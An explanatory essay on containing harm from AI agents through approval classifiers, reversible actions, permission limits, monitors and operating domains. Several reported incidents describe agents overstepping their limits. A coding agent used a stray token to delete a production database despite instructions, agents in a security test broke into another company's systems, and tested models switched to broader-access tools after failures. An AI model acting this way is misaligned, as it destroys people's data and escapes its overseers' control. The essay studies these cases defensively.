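Some evidence suggests that the classifier can handle new cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context about the code and data it protects, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught. Apollo produced both sets, so the new attacks may have resembled the old ones.

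Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users' choice of mode could explain part of this gap, because some return to manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure.

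Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. For actions that must never run, its configuration guide recommends a deny rule, which code applies before the classifier runs. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it allowed 11% of dangerous commands in the tester study. He also doubts that any classifier would catch a malicious software package whose instructions present it as a normal step in running the tests. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

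## When does keeping actions reversible make up for errors in new situations?

An approval check has to be right before the agent acts. The shop could instead let its agent take only actions that someone can undo, and correct mistakes afterwards. An action is irreversible if, once someone notices the error, nobody can undo its effects without too much expense or effort. Ruling out irreversible actions is an action limit that should be especially useful in novel situations, because nobody has to predict what the agent will get wrong, although someone still has to notice the mistake in time.

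### Paul Christiano's low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a mathematical version of this idea. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over a long period. He also assumes that developers keep retraining the system on the situations it encounters. When the mix of situations changes (distribution shift), the system may behave badly until it learns from the new cases, but its mistakes do little harm in total, even if nobody foresaw the difficult cases.

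Christiano's target is a total loss of order ρk√T, compared with a similarly capable system that does what people want. The symbols mean:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, including its later consequences.
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up.
- T is the total number of decisions.

"Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, here are three cases with a million decisions each:

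| Most that one decision can cost | k | Bound (ρk√T) | Most that all decisions could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 | $500,000 | $10 million |
| $10 | 1,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million for one decision, $10 for the rest | 50 | $50 billion | About $11 million |

In the first case, the bound rules out 95% of the possible loss. In the second, retraining is too slow, so the bound is no lower than the total loss if every decision went as badly as possible. In the third, a single dangerous decision raises ρ to $1 million, which makes the bound useless even though the other 999,999 decisions can cost no more than before.

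The delay k matters because an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone corrects it, as the refund agent would after the payment provider switched from cents to euros.

The argument for the bound starts by splitting the total loss into one loss per decision. Let Uₜ(a) be the expected value of everything that follows if the agent takes action a at step t and behaves correctly from then on. The loss at step t is the difference between Uₜ for the right action and Uₜ for the action the agent took. Suppose perfect behaviour would be worth $100, a first mistake lowers the best achievable result to $97, and a second lowers it to $95. The two losses are $3 and $2, which add up to the $5 shortfall. Training that reduces the loss at each step therefore reduces the total.

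Christiano then uses a result from online learning, the study of systems that adjust as they make decisions. If the system changes its settings slightly after each case, in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then for some kinds of system the total excess loss grows only in proportion to √T, where T is the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions therefore lead to about twice the excess loss. The result holds even if later cases don't resemble earlier ones, so distribution shift needs no separate treatment.

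The bound is informative only if T is larger than k². Otherwise ρk√T is at least as large as ρT, the total if every decision incurred the maximum loss. If the shop gets 200 emails a day and corrections take a day to reach the agent, k is 200, and the bound becomes informative after 40,000 emails, or 200 days. If corrections take a week, k is 1,400 and the wait is about 27 years. A real agent might learn much faster than in the worst case, but the shop couldn't infer that from the bound.

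### Where the argument can fail

Keeping actions reversible makes up for errors only if someone notices them, knows what the agent should have done, and retrains it before it handles too many similar cases. Suppose the refund agent wrongly turns down the widow who wants to return her late husband's order. She may give up without complaining, and the shop's records will show a closed case. If the shop scores the agent on how quickly it closes cases, retraining will reinforce the mistake. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can calculate how bad every decision really is, partly because some consequences take years to appear. He also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources.

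Many companies use a model that another company trained, so they may be unable to retrain it themselves. The shop can change the agent's instructions after an error, but then it has to trust the agent to apply the new instructions properly in other cases.

The proof of the √T result also doesn't cover neural networks. It assumes a convex loss, where a series of small improvements can't get stuck at a poor solution, and neural networks' losses aren't convex. Christiano still expects something similar to hold in practice, partly because if training fails to find the best settings, this should also limit the well-behaved system in the comparison. He presents this as a heuristic argument.

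Even if every decision is low-stakes, harm can build up in small steps that nobody understands. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, and argues that AI could still do great damage there. On a much smaller scale, the refund agent might accept slightly weaker proof of damage each month. Staff could reverse any of these refunds, but none would look bad enough on its own for them to do so.

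Christiano proposes the low-stakes setting as a simpler research problem, in which the main difficulty is giving the system a good objective. He leaves preventing catastrophes as a separate problem and doesn't claim that real deployments are low-stakes, so a developer who wants to use his argument has to make the deployment low-stakes first.

Being able to undo actions can help by lowering ρ. Suppose the agent wrongly gives a customer €45 in store credit, and cancelling the credit takes €2 of staff time. If staff catch 90% of such errors before the customer spends the credit, the expected cost per error is 0.9 × €2 + 0.1 × €45 = €6.30. If they catch none, it is €45. ρ refers to the worst decision, so its value depends on the errors that people are least likely to catch.

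### How engineers make actions reversible

The simplest method is to delay the action. The refund agent can save its reply as a draft for someone to send, or hold it in an outbox for an hour. The delay only helps if someone checks the message or new information arrives before it goes out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which holding external actions in a buffer and validating them before execution reduced irreversible mistakes.

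Other methods let the agent act but make its actions reversible. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action. Judging results would avoid the problem of permission prompts that don't show what a command will do. They accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

The GoEX system runs an agent's actions and lets the user undo them in one of two ways. The first is versioning, which keeps the earlier state. For files, GoEX uses Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. For databases, it leaves the agent's changes provisional until the user commits them, which makes them permanent, or cancels them. The database guarantees that cancelling works, but this method is slower, and other users may have to wait for the decision.

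The second way is to run an opposite action. If the agent has just added a row, for example, a language model writes a command to remove it. Nobody has to wait, but the model may write the wrong command. GoEX therefore has the model create a small mock database, runs the action and its reverse there, and reports the result to the user. Since the model also writes the test, the same error could affect both the test and the command.

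For outside services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reverses, and records whether each reverse worked. Patil and colleagues want to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once" for each new action. Developers who can't accept even one failure can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions on it, which in effect makes the table an allowlist of reversible actions.

Deletion is easier to reverse if the system keeps a copy. GoEX could save an email locally before deleting it from the user's account. Many online services delay permanent deletion for the same reason. The Register's *Dropbox* (2017) reports that a Dropbox employee said the company typically removed deleted files from its servers within 60 days. He was explaining how a bug had kept some files out of the permanent deletion process, so that they reappeared years after users deleted them. Delayed deletion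 can therefore keep data too long when deletion is the right action, such as when a customer has asked the shop to erase her data.

### Rolling back a longer task

An early mistake can affect many later steps. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, it may issue a credit, mark the item as returned and book a courier, and the shop would have to undo all three. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems for such cases. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the task, and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of the actions taken.

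Reversing an agent's error takes more than rewinding its conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that removing steps from the conversation doesn't undo a change to a file or a request sent to another service. The system also has to remove what the agent saved in its long-term memory during those steps, or the mistake may come back in a later session.

Restoring a snapshot of the agent's computer recovers its files but doesn't undo changes to outside services. The Planarian system therefore combines local snapshots with compensating actions for remote changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. For example, a courier company might refuse to cancel a collection an hour before pickup.

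Rolling an agent back to an earlier state can cause new errors. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that the restored agent has no memory of what it did after that state, so it may repeat an action that has already taken effect. For example, an agent that issues refunds could refund the same kettle twice. They propose keeping a separate log of irreversible actions and checking new requests against it after every restore, but they have not yet tested this.

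Some systems undo a failed attempt but let the agent learn from it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a record of previous attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback itself, for example when it keeps repeating actions without progress or realizes that an assumption was wrong. It then returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. This helps with mistakes the agent recognizes, but an agent that misjudges a new situation may not realize that it needs to roll back.

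Most research on long-running agents doesn't provide a way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

### What nobody can undo

Disclosure is the clearest example of an irreversible action. If the refund agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop can apologize and ask the recipient to delete the message, but it can't make them forget the address. A follow-up email also can't undo the hurt if the agent asks the widow for her husband's confirmation.

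When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues fall back on damage confinement, which means limiting the harm in advance through permissions. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send any. They suggest that the risk users will accept depends on the task, so a user might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but not a mistake at the bank. The developer could also have the agent ask for help before irreversible steps.

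Other actions are reversible only for a limited time. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, and can correct a wrong price until someone orders at that price. So the shop has to compare how long it can undo an action with how long it usually takes to notice an error. A 60-day recovery period for deleted files is long enough for a syllabus that a teacher uses every week, but may be too short for tax records that nobody opens until the following year.

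### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appear to be irreversible. The estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data. The staff validated the classifications against internal data where possible.

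If only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, a ban on irreversible actions would leave most calls untouched, but it could still affect many tasks. If each task takes 50 calls and each call has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks include at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). The true share is probably lower, since irreversible calls likely cluster in certain kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link calls into sessions to find out.

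Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents edit files repeatedly. Tasks with many calls also count for more in a sample like this. The refund agent might make just three calls for the cracked kettle: one to look up the order, one to refund it and one to send the reply. The last is irreversible, so the rate for this job is one in three. A rule against irreversible actions would prevent the agent from answering any customer unless a person sent the replies.

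Anthropic also could not tell whether an action took place in a live system or in a test, and the data end in early 2026. Reversing a deletion depends on having a working backup, and the text around a tool call may not show whether one exists.

### Two deletions and their backups

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described asking Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, he found a message from Claude admitting that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023. It had found one wrong page reference but hadn't corrected it. Claude asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox. He recovered everything through Dropbox's version history, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*.

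A month earlier, the makers of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, had lost the finished edit of an entire season. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. TV4's programme director also blamed a failed backup system. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. The raw footage survived, so the team can edit the season again, but Digital Trends reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

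| | Lecture notes | Television season |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI agent responsible? | Yes, by its own account | Disputed |
| What survived? | Earlier versions of all the files | The raw footage |
| Did the backup work? | Yes | No |
| Result | Full recovery | A new edit and a delay into 2027 |

Baude's case meets most of the conditions for a mistake that is easy to fix. The agent reported its error within hours at most, Baude knew which files he needed, and Dropbox, a separate service, still had them. The agent's honesty helped, but Baude would probably have noticed a missing syllabus anyway. If the agent had instead changed a few correct page numbers to wrong ones, Dropbox would still have had the old versions, but he might not have known to look for them.

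The Swedish case is weak evidence about how AI agents behave, since an agent may not have been involved. It is better evidence about backups, because the loss would have been just as large if an employee had pressed the wrong key. The surviving footage made the loss technically reversible, but reversing it meant months of work, so the deletion still counts as irreversible in the sense used here.

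People can't always stop a deletion in time. TechRadar mentions a case in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. Recovery then depends on copies the agent can't delete. A company can check its backups by restoring some files from them before the agent starts work, which is much easier than checking how the agent will behave in every situation.

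## What harm can an agent still do within its permissions?

Suppose the shop's refund agent has three tools, the refund tool rejects anything above €100, and the order records have backups that the agent can't reach. The agent can still do harm, often without breaking any rule or encountering an attacker.

### Refunds to the wrong people

A refund ceiling limits how much the agent pays, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying the wrong people. If a customer breaks her own kettle and claims it arrived cracked, the agent can refund her €45 without violating any rule. Restricting refunds to the original card stops strangers from collecting them, but rules about amounts or cards can't filter out false complaints.

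A cap on the daily total doesn't solve this either, because it has to leave room for legitimate refunds. Say these average €6,000 a day, and the shop sets the cap at €9,000 to allow for busy days. On an average day, the agent could pay €3,000 to people who aren't entitled to it without going over the cap. It could pay them more if it also turned down customers who were owed a refund.

Agents also use permitted tools when the task doesn't require them. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. "Check my balance" requires one tool, but an agent might also retrieve the customer's savings details and past transactions. On average, the models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. They made almost none when the request was precise, but when it was vague they called about 2.7 times as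 many tools as they needed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if leaving out a needed tool call were much worse than making an unneeded one. Let θ be the probability that the request needs a particular tool, c⁻ the loss from leaving out a needed call, and c⁺ the loss from making an unneeded one. Calling the tool has the lower expected loss whenever θ > c⁺/(c⁺ + c⁻). If leaving out a needed call is nine times as bad, the agent should call any tool that has more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of the results, not as a proven account of how the models work.

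The study strictly counted as excess every call that the user's literal words didn't require, but human annotators judged most of these calls unwanted or neutral. Giving the models an exact list of the tools each request needed greatly reduced the excess. Without such a list, making the models justify each planned call and dropping the unjustified ones reduced unnecessary exposure of private data by 43%.

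### Harmless permissions that combine

An agent that can look up customers' orders and send emails can send one customer's address to another, even though each action is harmless on its own.

Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such combinations, especially when a company has several agents. Suppose the refund agent can write notes on an order, and a delivery agent reads those notes and emails couriers. The refund agent can then affect the emails couriers receive, even though it has no tool for contacting them.

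To find these connections, Parisel draws a graph of the agents. It has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something that the second reads, or if the two can message each other. The connection must also reach a minimum score, which the company chooses. The score is higher when the agents' permissions span distant parts of the organization:

- 1/2 if the two resources have only the whole company in common
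- 1/8 if they belong to the same division
- 1/32 if they belong to the same team within it

A multiplier of up to 2 raises the score for sensitive resources. Parisel then counts an agent's authority as its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows in the graph. An arrow means only that one agent could influence another, so the graph helps reviewers decide where to look but doesn't show that harm will occur.

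Once the company has found a dangerous combination, it can add a rule about the order of actions. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of a program that may not send messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this by remembering a single fact:

| What the program has done so far | If it tries to read a file | If it tries to send a message |
|---|---|---|
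| Read no files | Allow, and move to the row below | Allow |
| Read at least one file | Allow | Stop it |

The rule works only if its definition of sending covers every way to send. Schneider warns that some ways may be hard to find. For example, an agent can pass on information by opening a web page whose address contains that information.

The rule is also too strict for the refund agent, which has to look up an order before it can reply. The shop instead needs a rule on data flow, such as one that lets a reply contain details only from the recipient's own order. It can check this using CaMeL's labels, which record where each value came from.

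### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider also proved a limit on what monitors like this can do. They watch a program's steps and stop it before a step that would break a rule. They can see what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. A monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule has three features:

- Each run of the program either obeys or breaks the rule by itself, without any comparison with other runs.
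- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Informally, they say that some particular bad thing never happens. Here is how several rules for the refund agent fare:

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above €100 | Yes | It can refuse the call |
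| No messages after reading a file | Yes | It only has to remember whether the agent has read one |
| No reply depends on another customer's data | Not exactly | One run doesn't show whether the reply would have changed if those data had been different |
| Every valid claim eventually gets a refund | No | However long the customer has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow |
| Every valid claim gets a refund within three days | No | The monitor can stop the agent, but it can't stop time |

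The last rule is a safety property, so having all three features isn't always enough. For the rule about other customers' data, the shop can enforce a stricter rule, such as ending the session if the agent opens a second customer's record. That would prevent the leak but also block some harmless work.

An agent that does nothing obeys every rule these monitors can enforce. Schneider gives the example of a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the seller can still take the money and do nothing. Likewise, no monitor of this kind can make the refund agent answer the widow's email. The shop would need a program that takes action itself, such as a timer that passes any email to staff after three days without a reply.

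The agent can also do harm by giving dangerous advice. Suppose the customer asks whether she can keep using the cracked kettle until a new one arrives, and the agent says yes. A rule against dangerous advice has all three features, because the agent breaks it at the moment it sends the message. But Schneider's monitors also need a test that a program can run on each step, and no simple test can identify dangerous advice. The €100 ceiling doesn't help either, since the agent hasn't paid anyone.

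The shop could restrict the reply tool to approved messages in which the agent fills in only the order number and the amount. This would prevent almost all bad advice, but the widow would get a stock reply. If the agent can write freely, a person or a classifier has to judge its replies, and either can miss harmful ones.

### A safe response in the wrong situation

Some actions, such as pulling over, are safe in almost every situation, so it is easy to treat them as always safe. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath it.

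The taxi wasn't a tool-calling agent, but its designers had also decided in advance how it should respond to trouble. After a collision, it could pull over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of another crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned:

| Time after impact | What happened |
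|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registered a side impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Its front wheel ran over her |
| 1.8 seconds | It stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connected, but the taxi was already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip made it start slowing down |
| 8.8 seconds | It came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

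Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the pedestrian survived and that engineering consultants blamed three errors: the taxi failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. According to Koopman, the consultants found no hardware or software failure. Her legs were in view of the taxi's cameras throughout, but its software didn't recognize them.

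After a minor knock from the side, pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stays in its lane blocks traffic and may be hit by another car. The harm h(x, a) of pulling over was low in the situations x that the designers had in mind, but very high in this one. A tighter limit on the action, such as a lower maximum speed, would have done little to reduce the harm, since the taxi never exceeded 7.7 mph while it dragged her.

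The designers could have made the response depend on the situation. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a crash until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. That rule relies on the perception that failed here. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. This second rule only required the taxi to detect that it had hit something, which it did, although it misjudged how. A rule is more likely to work in unforeseen situations if it depends on simple facts that the system can still detect when it misunderstands the rest.

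Waiting can also cause harm. Cruise had faced heavy criticism when its stalled taxis blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this may have encouraged the company to make them move quickly. After the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, *Cruise Llc*, the company updated the software in its supervised test cars and would repair its driverless cars before they returned to service.

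The refund agent could have the same problem on a smaller scale. The shop might treat store credit as the safe choice whenever the agent is unsure, because staff can cancel it. But store credit for the widow may go to her late husband's account, where she can't use it.

### Access that nobody meant to give

Unlike the shop, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, didn't know what its AI agent was allowed to do. On April 24, 2026, the agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers relied on.

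The company's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a login credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

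To do this, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave full access to Railway's API, including the command to delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds. Cursor had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may not be the real reason, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without a reliable record of what caused its choice. The token matters more for permissions than the explanation does, because PocketOS had in effect given the agent every power it could get from the files it could read, whatever the company intended.

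In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token had more access than it needed. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no narrower tokens, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited to one workspace, project or environment, but they might still allow too much within it. For instance, a token for managing the production system's domains might also be able to delete its data.

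Crane wants tokens that limit which operations an agent can perform as well as where it can perform them. PocketOS could also have kept production credentials off any machine where the agent worked, so that a mistake in staging couldn't affect live data. Railway later recovered the database and made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents use more access than they need, based on 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent could choose from six tools, three with narrow access and three with broad access. Any of the six could do the job if it worked. To check someone's calendar, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also reads email and files.

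The researchers made some calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary problems, such as connection errors. They counted the scenarios in which an agent used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones. Six of the 11 models did so more than 30% of the time. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Failures made agents much more likely to choose a broad tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but after trying one narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent also turned to broader access after something went wrong. Some of the switches in the study may have been reasonable, since an agent that has met two connection errors can't be sure a third narrow tool will work. But an agent with a broad tool as a fallback may use it because of an ordinary network fault.

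Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It reduced one small model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5%, but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer narrow tools worked better, but had less effect once tools started failing. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose narrow tools, its rate fell to 27.0%, a large improvement. Removing the broad tools brings the rate to zero, as long as the agent can't find another way to the same access.

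### When the boundary fails

All of these limits work only if the boundary around the agent holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an incident report OpenAI published the following month.

Schneider's result also holds only if the monitor sees every relevant step and can stop the program, and the program can't change the monitor. If the refund agent bypasses the refund tool, it can lose everything in the account it has access to.

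A second, separate limit on refunds helps. Schneider shows that several monitors used together enforce all their rules, so the shop's bank could apply its own limits too. The shop could also pay refunds from a separate account, add €9,000 to it each morning, and keep the credentials for its main account from the agent. Even if the refund tool's checks failed completely, the agent could spend only what was in the refund account.

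## How can the situations an agent meets be restricted?

Limits on the refund agent's tools do little to protect the widow, since even a small permitted refund or a polite stock reply may be wrong in her case. The shop could instead keep the agent from handling her email by deciding in advance which kinds of cases it gets, checking each email as it arrives, or having the agent hand off cases it doesn't recognize.

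### Why a narrower job makes tests more informative

A test result depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a model's probability of failure as Σₓ 1(x) · Pr(x), where Pr(x) is how often input x occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The probability of failure can therefore rise after testing if the inputs the model gets wrong become more common, even if the model hasn't changed.

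Suppose the refund agent mishandles 1% of routine emails and 20% of unusual ones:

| | Unusual emails | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the test | 5% | 1.95% |
| In use, without restrictions | 20% | 4.8% |
| In use, with all unusual emails sent to staff | 0% | 1% |

Without restrictions, the agent makes more than twice as many errors as expected from the test. If staff handle the unusual emails, the shop can estimate the agent's error rate from a test on routine emails alone. This assumes that the shop sorts the emails perfectly and that the test has a realistic mix of routine emails.

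Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a restricted area. A model looks for "No Entry" signs in video from a camera on the aircraft. Other software processes the video first, so that the images are the same type as those the model was trained on.

### Operating domains in driving and aviation

The idea of an operating domain comes from automated driving. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) describes the domain as covering conditions such as the environment, location and time of day. For example, a company might approve its driverless taxi only for certain streets, in daylight, below 40 mph and without snow. The European Union's aviation regulator uses a similar definition for AI systems in general.

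A domain needs a range for each condition and rules about combinations of conditions. For example, a safe landing speed depends on the weather and visibility.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) groups an aircraft system's operating conditions into three types: the surroundings, such as wind or the brightness of a camera image; the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude; and the health of its equipment, including whether the system must still work after a sensor fails.

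One example is a system that uses a model during take-off. The system's specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to sea level and above. The software around the model has to handle lower take-offs without it.

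In the same example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The developers can exclude these aircraft or raise the limit to, say, Mach 0.5. If they raise it, they need data on faster take-offs, because the training data should represent the whole domain.

Developers also use the domain to choose tests. Christensen and colleagues give the example of flying at night in rainy weather, defined as flying between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with some rain and cloud. A specific test then sets a starting value for each condition, such as 11 p.m. and light rain.

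Kaakai and colleagues also want the model to behave correctly at the limits of its domain. For the take-off model, one test of this is Mach 0.1 at sea level, and another is Mach 0.4 at sea level, where speed and altitude are both at a limit. The shop could similarly test a €100 refund on an order placed exactly a year ago.

The system also needs a plan for when it leaves its domain. If a monitor detects snow while the taxi is on the road, a person has to take over or the taxi has to stop safely. Stopping safely can be harder than it sounds, as the Cruise crash showed. This is easier for the refund agent because most emails can wait for staff, but the agent might discover that an order is three years old only after promising a refund.

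Writing the limits by hand is difficult when many conditions interact, so Christensen and colleagues derive the domain from recorded cases. Each recorded case i gives a new case x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is higher the more alike the two cases are. The combined score is α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)), and x is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.4 from two recorded cases combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If a case known to be outside the domain scores too high, the method shrinks the area around the recorded cases that contribute most to its score.

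### Proposals for general AI systems

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed operating domains for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks properly without an operating domain.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call for a separate check on the operating domain before a language-model agent carries out a plan. The check covers the physical surroundings, what the agent can perceive, context such as the time of day, rules about authorization, and social norms such as privacy.

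In an example from Bensalem and colleagues, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the check blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dim but still within the domain, so the robot may use it below a maximum speed. If conditions leave the domain, the system restricts the plan or a person takes over. The researchers sketch this design as a proposal and say keeping its guarantees valid as conditions change is still an open problem.

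A robot can measure how dark a corridor is, but the refund agent's situation consists mostly of what people write, and no sensor can detect that an email is about a bereavement. Ordinary code can check the age of an order, but the shop needs another way to sort emails by what they say.

### How IDx-DR screens patients and photographs

The medical device IDx-DR shows how strict input screening can be. It examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. It isn't an agent, because it gives one answer per patient and doesn't call tools. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

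The device's maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. The main conditions come from Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, and Abràmoff and colleagues describe the image check:

1. The patient must be at least 22 and have diabetes, with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The exclusions include pregnancy, blurred vision and past retinal surgery.
2. The photographs must come from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400.
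3. A separate algorithm checks four photographs for focus, color balance, exposure and the area of retina they show. If they aren't good enough, the operator learns why within seconds and can try again, if necessary after giving the patient drops to widen the pupils.
4. If the device still gives no result, the practice must retest the patient or refer them to an eye specialist.

The trial enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care practices, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Graders at a specialist reading center used separate photographs to decide who had more than mild disease. They completed this for 852 patients:

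| | Device detected disease | Device did not detect disease | No result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 10 | 208 |
| Mild or no disease | 65 | 556 | 23 | 644 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 33 | 852 |

The device gave a result for 819 patients, or 96.1%. Among them, after statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2%. Its specificity (the share of people without it whom it cleared) was 90.7%.

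An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower sensitivity partly to a tougher comparison, because its graders had wider, three-dimensional photographs. The trial also selected patients less narrowly. Its result is a better guide for a primary care practice because the device was tested with patients, staff and equipment similar to those in such a practice. The research team had ties to the maker, but the reading center graded the images.

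The system had to be tested again when it was adapted for a cheaper, handheld camera. That camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina, so the original trial couldn't show how well the new version would work with it. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study of the new version at eight practices.

### Screening what the refund agent reads

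The shop could use a topic filter, a program that reads each email before the agent does. It might pass complaints about damaged goods to the agent and send warranty disputes and legal threats to staff. Customers can describe the same problem in many ways, so the filter would probably need a learned model, which will sometimes let the wrong email through.

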